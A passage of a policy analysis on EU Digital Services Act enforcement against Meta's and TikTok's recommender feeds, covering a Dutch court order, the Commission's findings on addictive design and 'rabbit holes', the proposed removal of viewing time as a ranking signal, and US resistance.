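Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, obtained a court order about Facebook's and Instagram's feeds without waiting for the Commission to act. Both apps offered a feed without profiling, as the DSA requires, but they switched back to the profiled feed when people moved to another section or reopened the app, so people had to choose again each time.

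On 2 October 2025, less than a month before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep the user's choice and make the option easy to find. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission and EU regulators, not national courts, should decide these questions. Peers notes that the EU courts have not yet decided whether private parties can enforce the DSA.

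The order concerned a design feature, and Meta could leave its profiled ranker unchanged for everyone who didn't switch feeds. The reset also makes counts of people using the other feed hard to interpret, because low use could mean that people preferred the profiled feed or that they got tired of switching away from it repeatedly.

### Facebook and Instagram's "addictive design"

On 10 July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had not adequately assessed how these features affect users' physical and mental well-being.

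The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Anyone with a phone can check whether autoplay is off, but it is much harder to tell when a recommender has become less engagement-oriented. For example, Meta could cut the weight on likes by 1% and claim to have complied.

A regulator could make the demand more precise without interpreting the neural ranker. For instance, companies choose the weights in a value formula, so a regulator could limit how much of a post's score comes from predicted viewing time. The limit would be harder to apply to a system like Kuaishou's OneRec, which moved those weights into training.

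Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legality and function of the Commission's preliminary findings against Meta. If Meta changes its apps to avoid a fine, no court will decide whether the law required the change. Waiting for a final decision, however, would leave users with the current design until the case ends.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

The Commission's finding against TikTok on 6 November 2026 focuses more on the ranking itself. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommender.

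A rabbit hole, in this case, is a long run of similar videos that TikTok recommends because the user watched or liked earlier ones. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, so moderators who judge one video at a time would find nothing to remove. The investigators argue that such videos can harm people through repetition, especially when the subject is sadness or body image.

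The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. If it had split them evenly between two groups of accounts, the rule of thumb for audits gives the smallest rise it could reliably detect:

d = √(16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) ≈ 0.012

So at best the Commission could have detected a rise in one kind of video from 10% of a feed to about 11.2%. But it hasn't said how it divided them. It is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

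There is some outside support for the Commission's conclusion that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues also saw topics return, though only on accounts that had started watching them again. The Commission hasn't said whether its own accounts had also resumed watching the topics.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said it gives users direct control over what they see.

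#### What TikTok measured

TikTok had named the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, under the heading "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that the assessment contains little about it. TikTok rated it only as part of a broad category that also included extended use and comparing oneself with others. It rated that category "Medium-High" before accounting for its safeguards and "Medium" after.

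The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models meant to break up runs of similar videos. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition they allow. To support the lower rating, it cites how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether it works. TikTok also reports how many people have used its user controls, but not how the controls changed their feeds.

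Isola's preferred measure is how often, and for how long, people still get harmful runs of videos. TikTok may once have been able to calculate this. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report about an internal review of the case of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. This doesn't establish that the changes would have helped him, but by comparing that group with everyone else, TikTok could have measured how much repetition the changes prevented. Regulators should ask for this kind of evidence, which a company can produce no matter how hard its ranker is to interpret.

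#### Removing viewing time

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users explicitly ask for, and make its controls easier to reach. This is the only remedy in these cases that would clearly change how a ranker works.

Its effect on a value formula is easy to see. Suppose a feed gives a weight of 1 to a predicted like, 0.02 to each expected second of viewing and −5 to a predicted "not interested":

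| Invented video | P(like) | Expected seconds | P(not interested) | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About loneliness | 0.02 | 30 | 0.04 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Recipe | 0.06 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The video about loneliness ranks first only because the user is likely to keep watching it. Without viewing time, the recipe wins.

Setting that weight to zero might not be enough, though. The ranker may still use what the user watched, and for how long, to estimate the chance of a like. The candidate stage may also search for videos similar to those the user lingered over, which would leave the ranker few recipes to choose from. The Commission would have to say which of these uses of viewing history TikTok must end.

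Without inspecting the model, an investigator could check whether TikTok still relies on viewing time. They could use the Kaplan team's method of copying account histories to create two groups of accounts with identical likes but different viewing times. If the two groups' feeds differed by more than chance would explain, TikTok would still be relying on viewing time.

The remedy has drawbacks. YouTube adopted watch time as a remedy for clickbait. People also press like on very few videos, so a feed that uses only explicit signals has much less data to learn from. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that explicit signals are ambiguous as well. Some people like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, even though they don't want to see more of it.

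The German group counts this as the fifth preliminary finding in a case that began in February 2024, and no final decision has penalised TikTok. The Commission could order temporary measures if it saw a risk of serious harm, but it hasn't done so here. The group puts the maximum fine at around €10 billion. For any company, a fine at the 6% ceiling would equal about six years of extra revenue from a ranker that raised revenue by 1%. A final decision could also order TikTok to change the feed.

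### Resistance in court and in Washington

The United States government has taken X's side. President Trump described the fine as censorship, and a few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's appeal at the EU's General Court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was enforcing its laws objectively and had "a solid case".

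Companies have mostly lost their earlier challenges. Zalando and Amazon both failed to persuade the General Court that the DSA's heavier duties should not apply to them, and both have appealed. Amazon won a temporary exemption from publishing data about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it. X's appeal could affect the later cases more than these challenges do, because it concerns whether a company broke the rules rather than who has to follow them.

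It is hard to tell whether American pressure has slowed the Commission. The Commission has issued two preliminary findings against Meta since July and extended its investigation of X, but it has not reached a final decision on an American company's recommender. The case against TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, has also gone on for nearly three years, so American pressure can't fully explain the delays.

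The proposed repeal of the 2019 regulation would also weaken the EU's rules by removing one of their most demanding requirements for explaining a ranking.

The Commission is also proposing new limits on design. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. Because the rule would bar only sole reliance on these signals, a company might comply by adding one survey question with a tiny weight. A planned Digital Fairness Act may require platforms to let users turn off autoplay and infinite scroll. Together, these proposals would shift regulation away from making companies explain their rankings and toward restricting what they can build.

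### Would a readable ranker have made a difference?

The cases give little support for the idea that regulators turned to effects and design because they can't interpret neural rankers, although the timing fits. An official said that the tests of TikTok "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The DSA's duties on systemic risk would also apply in the same way to a platform that used logistic regression.

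A ranker that is easy to interpret can also produce rabbit holes. YouTube's 2010 system worked outwards from seed videos, so someone who watched several videos about loneliness would have got more of them, each with an accurate explanation. The harm the Commission alleges comes from the whole sequence of videos, so explaining a single score would not reveal it. Measuring a feed's effects is therefore the right way to decide whether it harms people, even when the ranker is easy to interpret.

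The case for interpreting the model is stronger for the remedy. The Commission assumes that viewing time causes much of the repetition when it tells TikTok to drop it. Likes, the candidate search or a weak dispersion model could be responsible instead, and TikTok disputes the Commission's account of how its system works. An engineer could have checked this in the 2010 system by counting how many repeated videos came from seeds the user had only watched and how many from seeds they had liked. Testing a neural ranker requires changing one signal at a time and rerunning the feed. The Commission can demand the data and explanations needed for that test, and it should have the results before it orders TikTok to remove viewing time.
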